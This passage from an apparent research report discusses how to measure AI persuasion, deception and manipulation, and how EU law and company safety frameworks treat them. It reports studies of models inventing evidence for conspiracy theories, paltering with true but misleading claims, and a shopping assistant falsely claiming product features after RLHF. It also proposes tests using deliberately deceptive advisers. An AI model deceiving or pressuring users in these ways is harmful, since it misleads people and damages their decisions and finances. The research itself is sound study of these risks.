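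One way to handle the overlap is to count false claims about the persuader separately from false claims about the subject. Readers could then see how much of the Reddit accounts' deceptiveness score came from claims to be a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. Checking such claims requires knowing who ran the account, because a web search can't show whether an anonymous commenter is a counsellor.

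### Checking the claims

The most common measure is the share of a model's factual claims that are accurate. In 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the checkable claims in each message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. Claims averaged 77 across all the models, and 81% scored above 50, the researchers' cutoff for accuracy.

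Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a lower cutoff in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, counting a claim as false only if it scored below 40. A claim rated 45 would count as inaccurate in the first study but not as false in this one, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

The result also depends on which claims researchers include. Costello and colleagues found about 35 claims per conversation, but only 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the belief in question. They left out the rest, which included truisms and vague generalities, because a persuader can hide a lie among trivial truths. If every claim counted, an adviser that invented one return figure and made nineteen true remarks about how funds work would be 95% accurate.

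Some claims are not settled as either true or false. Jones and Bergen point out that views about what is true change over time and differ between societies, and that researchers bring their own biases to the question. A checker can look up a fund's return for last year, but can't so easily settle whether the fund "suits cautious investors".

Paltering is the main form of deception that claim-by-claim checking misses. A checker would rate the adviser's statement about 6% average growth as accurate and wouldn't consider the year the adviser left out.

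### Checking what the target believes

Researchers can detect palters, which are true statements meant to mislead, by measuring whether the target ends up with false beliefs. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. By this definition, a chatbot is deceptive when it repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because its training rewarded it for imitating human text rather than for finding out what is true.

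The quiz that Liu and colleagues used to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid humans also measured false beliefs. Each of 888 people answered ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with Claude or a paid human. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that the persuader's input might not be helpful.

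| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the truth | Correct answers when it argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it was deceptive and raised it by 12.2 when it was truthful. Deception had the slightly larger effect in points, but accuracy also had more room to fall than to rise. Claude's truthful arguments closed about 41% of the gap between 70.2% and a perfect score (12.2 / 29.8), while its deceptive ones covered about 22% of the distance to zero (15.1 / 70.2).

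The researchers also reported compliance, or how often people chose the answer that the persuader wanted. Claude's compliance rate was 88.6% for right answers and 45.7% for wrong ones. People would have chosen most of the right answers anyway, so this gap makes the advantage of arguing for the truth look larger than it is. Compliance rates mean little unless they are compared with the results of people who took the quiz alone.

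In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was at least as harmful. It lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% on a quiz that included questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

Claude also became less convincing over the ten questions when it argued for wrong answers, with compliance falling by about 1.6 points per question. Compliance showed no reliable decline when Claude argued for right answers, and the paid humans showed no decline in either case. The researchers suggest that people learned to discount Claude's arguments after recognising that some were wrong. If so, a test with a single conversation may overstate how well a bank's adviser could deceive the same customer for years.

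Measuring beliefs requires questions with known answers, and it misses lies that nobody believes. It also can't distinguish lies from honest mistakes, or show which statements made beliefs less accurate. Liu and colleagues called an attempt deceptive if the persuader argued for a wrong answer, even though a persuader can do that using only true facts. The False Claim test, which counts how often a target repeats a falsehood, also depends on both how persuasive and how deceptive the model is.

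### Checking a model against itself

To separate lies from mistakes, researchers can compare what a model tells a user with what it says is true when they ask it separately. Liang and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions. They treated the probability that a model gave to "true" as its belief, p, and recorded whether it told the user that the statement was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index measures how loosely the two are connected:

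BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. Suppose a model gives 50 statements about a fund a 90% chance of being true and another 50 a 10% chance. If it tells savers that the first 50 are true and the rest are false, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also presents 40 of the second 50 as true, r falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to about 0.67.

The index measures indifference to truth, so it can miss systematic lying. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would have a correlation of −1 and an index of 0, which is the same index as a perfectly honest model. Liang and colleagues therefore also check whether the correlation is positive or negative.

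They used this approach to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give responses people rate highly. In their tests, a shopping assistant running on Llama-3-8b answered customers who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant's product list either stated whether the cheapest item had the feature or left this blank. The table shows how often the assistant claimed the item had the feature.

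| What the product list showed | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was missing | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The model's separate answers suggested that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than much more confused about them. A fact-check alone would have identified the false claims but not explained them.

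Comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs can't detect paltering, which is misleading someone with statements the model treats as true. This comparison also doesn't count a sincerely repeated mistake as deception. The model's "belief" is its answer to a question, so it may change with the question's wording.

Liang and colleagues used an AI judge to look for palters in responses from 100 kinds of assistant across 2,400 scenarios. One example was "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", from an assistant that left out the fund's high risks. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, depending on the category, but the raters barely agreed with one another about palters and the other kinds of bullshit (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18).

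Rogers and colleagues' participants did much better, correctly sorting an average of 7.9 out of nine examples into lies, palters and omissions. The examples were written to be clear, but they also stated what the speaker knew. Raters might therefore agree more about an AI adviser if they could see the information it had about the fund as well as what it told the saver.

The next table shows how the three checks would treat different kinds of behaviour by the adviser.

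| What happens | Is a claim false? | Are the saver's beliefs less accurate? | Does the adviser contradict itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It inflates a return and she believes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It inflates a return and she doesn't believe it | Yes | No | Yes |
| It repeats a wrong figure that it also gives when asked separately | Yes | Yes, if she believes it | No |
| It mentions only the good years and she decides the fund is safe | No | Yes | No |
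| It falsely says it has no stake in her choice | Yes, but the checker must know about the fee | About the adviser, if she believes it | Yes, if it has information about the fee |

Only the check on beliefs catches the palter in the fourth row, and only if the researcher thinks to ask the saver about risk.

### Methods that increase persuasion and reduce accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments show a trade-off between accuracy and persuasive effect, which is why it matters to report both. The table breaks down this trade-off in percentage points.

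| Change to the model | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the newer GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of the older one (August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having a second model pick the reply it predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

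The most persuasive prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, also made some models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 62% with this prompt and 78% with the others. GPT-4.5's share was 56% with this prompt and 70% with the others in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

More advanced models weren't always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a small Llama model. GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower.

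The researchers also looked at the combinations of model, prompt and training that they expected to persuade most. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. A test should report both the rate and the number of inaccurate claims, because here the rate less than doubled while the number rose about sevenfold.

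None of this shows that errors caused the extra persuasion. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the experiments with several universities, offers another explanation. A model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones and start producing weaker or less accurate material.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested whether models are more persuasive when they argue for the truth. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model that argued for or against the theory. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so a model arguing for one was nearly always promoting a falsehood.

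| Model | Instructions about truth | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | May invent evidence | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | May invent evidence | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o | Must be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent evidence | +23.2 | 40.7% | −17.1 |
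| Grok 4 | May invent evidence | +20.9 | 82.1% | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent evidence | +16.1 | 88.6% | −25.3 |

The experiments had no control group without persuasion, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them. Arguing against the theories produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

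In the same experiment, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and found the model about equally unbiased either way. Asking targets whether a persuader seemed honest or well informed is therefore a poor way to measure deceptiveness.

The false beliefs were easy to correct, at least straight away. The researchers told people that the model had misled them and had another model rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

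Participants' beliefs also changed more readily than what they were willing to say in public. In the final experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat. The share who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 points after models argued against it. It rose by at most 8.8 points after any model argued for it, and that rise could be due to chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of those conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Its low deceptiveness reflects its general unwillingness to promote the theories, so the experiment can't show how well it could lie.

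#### What the accuracy instruction changed

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly affected its ability to counter them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't do as asked. In 14.8% of conversations it made no attempt to promote the theory, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average change in the rest, x, must then satisfy

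0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

which gives x ≈ 7.8. The conversations where the model didn't try therefore explain about 3.3 points of the reduction, and weaker persuasion in the others explains about 4.1. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model not doing as asked, but on this estimate slightly more than half came from weaker persuasion.

The remaining 7.8 points show how much a model can mislead people while saying mostly true things. GPT-4o's claims averaged 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy when it promoted a theory under this instruction and 89.9 when it argued against one. A regulator who saw only those scores would think the model was almost equally honest in both cases. Costello and colleagues believe the model paltered by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

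### Does falsehood itself persuade?

A false claim might persuade people because it is more striking than the truth, or only because it is one more claim. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing all the conditions in their 2025 experiments:

change in attitude = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

When the total number of claims is fixed, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim, so c measures how much more an inaccurate claim persuades than an accurate one. The value of c was not reliably above zero in any of the three experiments. This suggests that inaccurate claims don't persuade more than accurate ones, but it doesn't show that they fail to persuade, because if c is zero, both kinds of claim add the same amount of persuasion.

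Telling a model to make things up raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if falsehoods were much more persuasive than truths, the effect of such a small increase would have been too small for the experiment to detect.

The newer models in the conspiracy experiments differed far more in how much they lied. Gemini 3 Pro's share of false claims was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini changed beliefs less. This is weak evidence, because there were only three models and they also differed in many other ways, but it gives no sign that models that lie more are more persuasive.

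The accuracy instruction provides the best evidence that falsehood helps persuasion. With or without it, GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation and made about 12 relevant, checkable claims (averaged over conversations for and against the theories). Yet when GPT-4o complied and promoted the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive with the instruction as without it. The amount of material can't easily explain that difference. However, the two versions had separate groups of participants, whose average ages were 48 and 59. The instruction also asked for sound logic, so it may have removed bad arguments as well as false facts.

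However, when standard GPT-4o promoted a theory without the accuracy instruction in the same research, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. But those conversations may have been about theories with more true facts to draw on, such as ones involving real government secrecy.

These findings are consistent with each other if lying is more useful when fewer facts support the model's case. Most political proposals have real facts in their favour, so a model that avoids a false claim can usually use a true one instead. A false conspiracy theory has fewer, so a model that can't invent evidence has to use weaker points. If that is right, the bank's adviser would lose few sales of a good fund under a rule against false claims, but many more sales of a bad one.

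## Which properties laws and company safety frameworks depend on

A rule against false claims would still let the bank's adviser hide the fee or press the saver to decide tonight. Other rules cover those tactics, but they depend on different facts about the conversation. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some manipulation and separately requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. A voluntary code for developers uses another standard, and the developers' own safety frameworks use still others.

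### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that authorities must assess each case individually. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

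The table shows what someone applying each phrase would have to measure. It is based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which aren't binding on the EU's Court of Justice.

| Wording in Article 5(1)(a) | What to measure | Property or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques | Whether people are unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does to them | Covertness |
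| Purposefully manipulative techniques | Whether the technique undermines free choice, including in people who can see it but can't resist it | Covertness or intensity |
| Deceptive techniques | Whether the system presents false or misleading information | Deceptiveness |
| Materially distorting behaviour | Whether people decide differently from how they otherwise would have | Persuasive effect |
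| Impairing an informed decision | What people know about their options, the risks and the system's influence on them | Covertness and deceptiveness, through what people know and believe |
| Significant harm | Injury, psychological damage or financial loss | Harm |

One kind of technique is enough, but the distortion and the harm must be present too. A covertness score alone therefore can't show whether a system is legal.

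#### Subliminal techniques

The ban in the first proposal for the EU AI Act depended only on covertness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, that proposal banned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) distinguish a narrow and a broad sense of "subliminal" in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. In the narrow sense, people don't notice the stimulus, such as an image flashed too quickly to see. In the broad sense, they may notice the stimulus but not the attempt to influence them, how it works or how it affects their thinking. Franklin and colleagues recommended the broad sense, and the Commission's interpretation is close to it.

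The choice between the narrow and broad senses of "subliminal" matters a lot for chatbots. The saver can read every word the adviser writes, so nothing in its messages is subliminal in the narrow sense. A remark about her children might be subliminal in the broad sense if she doesn't realise the adviser included it to sell her the fund. To test for this, researchers would have to ask her what she thought the remark was for.

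Even then, a technique wouldn't be manipulative just because users were unaware of it. The European Commission gives the example of an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language. It doesn't consider the app manipulative if it operates transparently and users freely agree to the techniques. A test that measured only whether users noticed each cue would wrongly count such an app as manipulative.

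#### Purposefully manipulative techniques

This phrase can cover open pressure. The Act's preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so the phrase might cover a chatbot that used guilt as openly as Mike did with his daughter. Franklin and colleagues also cite guilt trips as a reason not to rely on covertness alone, although they consider it a good proxy for manipulation in general.

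The Commission's guidelines are less clear about how much covertness matters. They cover techniques that people can see, but also call the "primarily covert nature of the influence" a key element of the ban. A regulator who relied on the second passage might measure only covertness and miss an adviser that openly badgers people into buying. Rating the pressure in the transcript would help, but it wouldn't show whether those people could resist.

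A technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no person intended the manipulation. The European Commission explains that a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because using them earns higher ratings from people during training. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A system's propensity to manipulate is therefore relevant, since one guilt trip in a thousand conversations could be incidental, but an AI adviser that uses guilt whenever a customer hesitates is behaving systematically.

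#### Deceptive techniques

The Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their choices. It also uses EU consumer law as a guide to when influence distorts a decision. Under that law, accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. The ban could therefore cover true but misleading statements about the fund, so a regulator would need to check customers' beliefs as well as the adviser's claims.

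The guidelines say that a system that sometimes makes things up may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes where serious harm is likely. Comparing what the model says in a sales pitch with its answers to the same questions in other contexts would help distinguish honest mistakes from lies.

Franklin and colleagues' proposed definition focuses on false impressions of the system itself, including its goals, abilities and effects. It clearly covers an adviser that falsely claims to be neutral, but less clearly covers one that inflates a fund's returns. Counting false claims about the adviser separately from false claims about the fund would let a regulator apply either definition.

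#### An impaired decision

To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI may be affecting their behaviour. The saver's decision could be uninformed because she has false beliefs about the fund or because she doesn't know that the adviser is steering her. A researcher could measure these two problems separately by asking her about the fund's risks and then about the adviser's aim.

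The legal test also depends on whether the saver would otherwise have decided differently. An experiment with a control group can estimate this for savers as a group, but very different patterns can produce the same average effect. An average rise of 10 points in willingness to buy could mean that every saver's willingness rose by 10 points, or that it rose by 50 for a fifth of savers and didn't change for the rest (0.2 × 50 = 10). The second pattern looks more like the substantial distortion that the legal test requires.

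Regulators need to show only that the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targets, not that anyone's behaviour has already changed. The European Commission also allows regulators to consider particular people when this average is a poor guide, such as when a system tailors its manipulation to each person. A test on a broad sample could miss an adviser that doesn't manipulate most savers but exploits the few who mention money troubles.

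#### Significant harm

The final condition, significant harm, excludes a lot of bad conduct. If the adviser tells the saver that the fund charges 0.5% a year when it charges 1.5%, the lie costs her about £200 a year on £20,000. Even if the adviser was forceful, secretive and dishonest, that loss may not count as significant harm. Losing all her savings to a fraudulent investment sold by a chatbot would be much more likely to count.

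The Commission's factors for judging harm include its severity, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. None of these is a property of the message, so two customers could get the same sales pitch and suffer very different harm. The £200 lie could still be illegal under EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading practices that are likely to change what a consumer buys.

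### The duty to say that a chatbot is AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that amendments to the Act in July 2026 postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but not this one. Providers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but that delay didn't apply to chatbot disclosure.

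The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI depends on one layer of covertness, whether the source is hidden. Providers don't have to tell people when the AI is already obvious, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where the average person would have almost no doubt. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice.

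Checking whether a notice works means asking people what they were talking to, rather than measuring how far their beliefs moved. In the experiments on AI labels, the labels made no reliable difference to persuasion, but a label like that can still meet the legal duty.

The adviser could comply with this duty and still hide its aim. The Commission says AI agents, such as those that negotiate or make purchases, should also disclose whom they act for. If the bank's adviser counted as an agent, it would have to say it was acting for the bank. That might make the saver suspicious, but it wouldn't tell her about the fee or the bank's instruction to promote one fund.

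*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) argues that disclosure also does little about harm that builds up slowly. A therapy chatbot could worsen someone's mental health over months of conversation even if they always knew it was AI. Krook adds that labels may even increase people's trust. Disclosure isn't a defence under the Act, so a chatbot that meets the disclosure duty can still break the ban on manipulation.

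### The Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its short list of risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess includes "harmful manipulation". The Code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

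The Code, unlike Article 5(1)(a), is about what a model could enable, so a developer has to test what the model can do as well as what it usually does. Changes in belief count even if they don't lead to a decision. The Code emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, but influence doesn't have to be hidden to count. A developer would therefore want to measure persuasive effect, deceptiveness and detection. The definition doesn't mention pressure, though a model could use pressure to persuade.

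The Act and the Code both refer to methods of manipulation as well as outcomes, so a developer that measured only outcomes would miss part of what each one covers. Akbulut and colleagues interpret both texts as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, which fits the Act's requirement of significant harm but not the references to methods.

### What companies measure

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold depends on effect and expected harm, regardless of the method the model uses.

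The company reported results for Gemini 3 Pro in the model card and a separate safety report. Akbulut and colleagues later described the methods in detail and added figures for how often the model used manipulative cues. They call the change in people's beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because manipulation and ordinary persuasion may both contribute to it. A model could therefore score highly on a test for harmful manipulation by giving people good arguments.

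OpenAI used to grade its models' persuasiveness under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. Those categories now cover only risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm would be severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

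The campaigning ban depends on who is using the model and why, so a truthful, gentle and open campaign message could still break it. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour prohibit steering users by hiding relevant facts or using psychological manipulation. Checking compliance would require measuring covertness and deceptiveness, which the company's earlier win rates and payment totals didn't measure separately.

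Anthropic's late-2025 system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 report automated audits of the models' behaviour. One AI model puts the tested model through many simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts for problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These scores measure how often a model behaves badly, but not whether it would change a real person's mind.

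| Company results | Intensity | Covertness | Deceptiveness | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's original Gemini 3 Pro results | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reported, for real people |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Only as part of a combined cue rate | Not reported, though the model's goal was hidden | Only as part of a combined cue rate | Reported, for real people |
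| OpenAI's persuasion games, up to GPT-4.5 | Not reported | Only as part of the MakeMeSay win rate | Not reported | Reported, for simulated targets |
| Anthropic's behavioural audits | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Reported, from transcripts | Not reported |

Readers therefore can't use these results to rank the three companies' models. A Claude model with a low deception score might still be very persuasive, and a Gemini model with a large persuasive effect might persuade without deceiving people.

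### Should rules depend on harm alone?

One could object that regulators should care about harm, whatever method caused it. If the adviser's flattery leads the saver to a cheap and suitable fund, punishing the bank seems pointless. Rules about methods may also discourage useful persuasion, such as a health chatbot's emotional appeal to see a doctor. The Act is partly consistent with this view, since its ban doesn't cover manipulation without significant harm.

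Developers have to judge a model before its release, when it hasn't yet harmed anyone. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm in an experiment to find out whether a model is dangerous, so they measured changes in low-stakes decisions instead. Such a test can show that a model influences choices, but someone still has to judge whether it would influence decisions about real savings as much, and how much damage that would do.

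The law doesn't remove this difficulty. The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, which the European Commission says can include studies of deceptive AI, but research ethics and data protection rules still apply. The Act's separate exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a bank couldn't rely on it to try out a manipulative AI adviser on its customers.

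Small harms that add up across many people are another reason to look at methods. If the adviser told the £200 lie to a million savers, the savers would together lose £200 million a year. Akbulut and colleagues cite such accumulation as a reason to study harm below the Act's threshold. The Commission considers the number of victims, but it also says that the effect on individuals must always be significant, so the ban might not cover even this case.

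Examining a model's methods isn't a good substitute for measuring its effects, because the rate of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict influence in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. A developer can use transcripts to find and remove false claims or threats before release, but needs experiments with people to learn how far the model can change their decisions.

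## A test that varies and reports the three properties separately

Experiments on AI persuasion usually try to vary one of the three properties, but another often changes with it. A test that varied intensity, covertness and deceptiveness independently would show how much each adds to the persuasive effect. The design below is a proposal, though researchers have already tried most of its parts. It uses the bank's AI adviser, which tries to sell savers the bank's own fund.

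### Setting up the groups

In this factorial design, each property has two levels. Researchers randomly assign savers to the eight advisers from the saver example, one for each combination of levels. A ninth group talks with an adviser that has no fund to promote. This group's ratings are the baseline for the persuasive effect, and the share of its members who report steering is the false-alarm rate for d'.

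To vary intensity, the researchers tell the adviser either to recommend the fund once or to return to it in every message and make refusing awkward. The forceful version could otherwise sell more just by giving more facts, so both versions use the same fact sheet and the same limits on length and number of claims. A separate experiment should test the effect of the amount of material.

The test should vary covertness by changing what the savers know, while keeping the adviser's instructions the same. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* provides a template. It kept the chatbot the same for everyone and checked whether people remembered the disclosure, as 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label did. At the bank, savers in the open groups would see a card that names the fund, gives the yearly fee and says the adviser's job is to promote the fund. Savers in the hidden groups would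 see a card of the same length about opening hours. If a saver asks about fees, the adviser would refer her to the bank's terms, which is evasive but equally so in all the groups.

A second version of the test could use written messages, since conversations may still drift apart once savers know different things.

To vary deceptiveness, the researchers give half the advisers a fact sheet with the fund's correct figures and the other half a sheet with three figures altered in the fund's favour. An adviser with no indication that its figures are wrong has no reason to refuse, and it argues as fluently as the others. This comparison measures how false figures affect savers, but not whether the model would lie. Testing that requires a separate run in which the model has the correct figures and a reason to misstate them, as in Zaman and colleagues' sales task. The falsehoods should concern only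 the fund, since a lie about the adviser's own aim would change covertness too.

After the conversations, the researchers measure the levels of intensity, covertness and deceptiveness they achieved. Raters who don't know which group each transcript came from score the pressure in it, fact-checkers count the false claims, and savers say who they think gains from a sale. Each change to the adviser or the card should affect the score for the property it targets and leave the other two roughly the same. A pilot study would reveal any instruction that changes two properties at once, as the order to hide the aim did in the sponsored-books experiment.

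### Reading the results

A simple equation describes the eight groups:

y = β₀ + β_I·I + β_C·C + β_D·D + β_IC·I·C + β_ID·I·D + β_CD·C·D + β_ICD·I·C·D + error

Here y is how far a saver's rating of the fund moved, minus the average movement in the control group. I, C and D stand for intensity, covertness and deceptiveness, and each equals +½ at its high level and −½ at its low level. With this coding, β₀ is the average persuasive effect across the eight groups. The main effects are β_I, β_C and β_D. For example, β_I is the average for the four forceful groups minus the average for the four mild ones. The remaining terms are interactions, which show whether the effect of one property depends on the others.

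The results in this table are invented.

| Force | Aim | Facts | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Open | True | 7 |
| Mild | Open | False | 10 |
| Mild | Hidden | True | 9 |
| Mild | Hidden | False | 12 |
| Forceful | Open | True | 5 |
| Forceful | Open | False | 8 |
| Forceful | Hidden | True | 13 |
| Forceful | Hidden | False | 16 |

The average effect is 10 points. Hiding the aim adds 5 points on average (12.5 − 7.5), and false figures add 3 (11.5 − 8.5). Force adds 1 (10.5 − 9.5), so a regulator who looked only at the main effects might decide that force hardly matters.

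But the 1 point is an average of two opposite effects. Force makes the adviser 2 points less persuasive when savers know its aim and 4 points more persuasive when they don't, so β_IC is 4 − (−2) = 6. Disclosing the aim would therefore make the forceful adviser 8 points less persuasive and the mild one only 2. Real savers might behave like this if pressure made them resist mainly when they knew the adviser was selling something. Nobody has shown this, and experiments that vary one property at a time can't test for it.

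### How many people the test needs

For a main effect, the test compares one half of the savers with the other. The number of savers needed is

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest effect worth finding. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With a standard deviation of 20 points and an effect of 3 points, N = 4 × 7.84 × 400 / 9, or about 1,400 people. The same 1,400 people serve for all three main effects, whereas three separate experiments would need 4,200.

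An interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on only half the sample. This replaces the 4 in the formula with 16, so detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 5,600 people, or 700 per group. The control group needs at least another 700. Detecting an interaction of the same size among all three properties would take about 22,000 people, which is more than most teams could afford.

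A standard deviation of 20 is realistic if the analysis adjusts for people's starting opinions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made that adjustment, and the margin of error around its 6.77-point difference corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19.5. The same difference equalled 0.25 unadjusted standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. A test with that much variation would need nearly twice as many participants.

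Inattention also increases the number of people the test needs. If only 78% of savers took in the disclosure, roughly as in that experiment, and it changed those savers' ratings by 3 points, the average effect across all savers would be 2.3 points. The test would then need about 2,300 people instead of 1,400.

### What to report

The equation describes what makes an adviser persuasive. To compare two models, researchers also need to know how each behaves when told only to sell the fund. The next table gives invented results for such a comparison.

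| Measure | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 10 points | 10 points |
| Pressure, rated from 0 to 3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Factual claims per conversation | 8 | 21 |
| False claims per conversation | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Detection (d') | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Refusals | 2% | 31% |
| Savers both moved and unaware | 6% | 20% |

Adviser A pushes hard, and most savers can tell. Adviser B pushes gently but delivers far more material, a tenth of it false, and few savers notice that it is steering them. B also refuses nearly a third of the time. If refusals persuade nobody, B moves people by 10 / 0.69 ≈ 14.5 points when it doesn't refuse, so removing its safeguards would make it more persuasive than A.

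The last row uses the subtraction suggested for the sponsored-books experiment. Suppose 20% of the control group choose the fund, and 18% choose it and report no steering. Among B's customers the figures are 50% and 38%. The share of B's customers who were both moved and unaware is then about 38 − 18 = 20%. This is probably a slight underestimate, because some customers who would have chosen the fund anyway notice the steering and so aren't counted in the 38%.

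After comparing nine persuasion tests, Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using more than one task, counting indirect refusals as well as open ones, reporting how strongly scores correlate with general capability, and using a second judge or simulated target where possible. Researchers should also separately count claims that nobody can check, such as that "most people in your position" choose the fund.

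A regulator can use the seven numbers to decide whether to approve a product by setting a limit for each row or combining the rows with weights that suit the decision. The separate rows are still needed because a combined score doesn't show whether the adviser lied. Fixing the list of rows and the headline figure before the test is a fairly simple way to keep a company from advertising whichever row flatters it. If a regulator wants only one figure, the share of savers both moved and unaware is a reasonable choice, but it would miss an adviser that bullies people openly.

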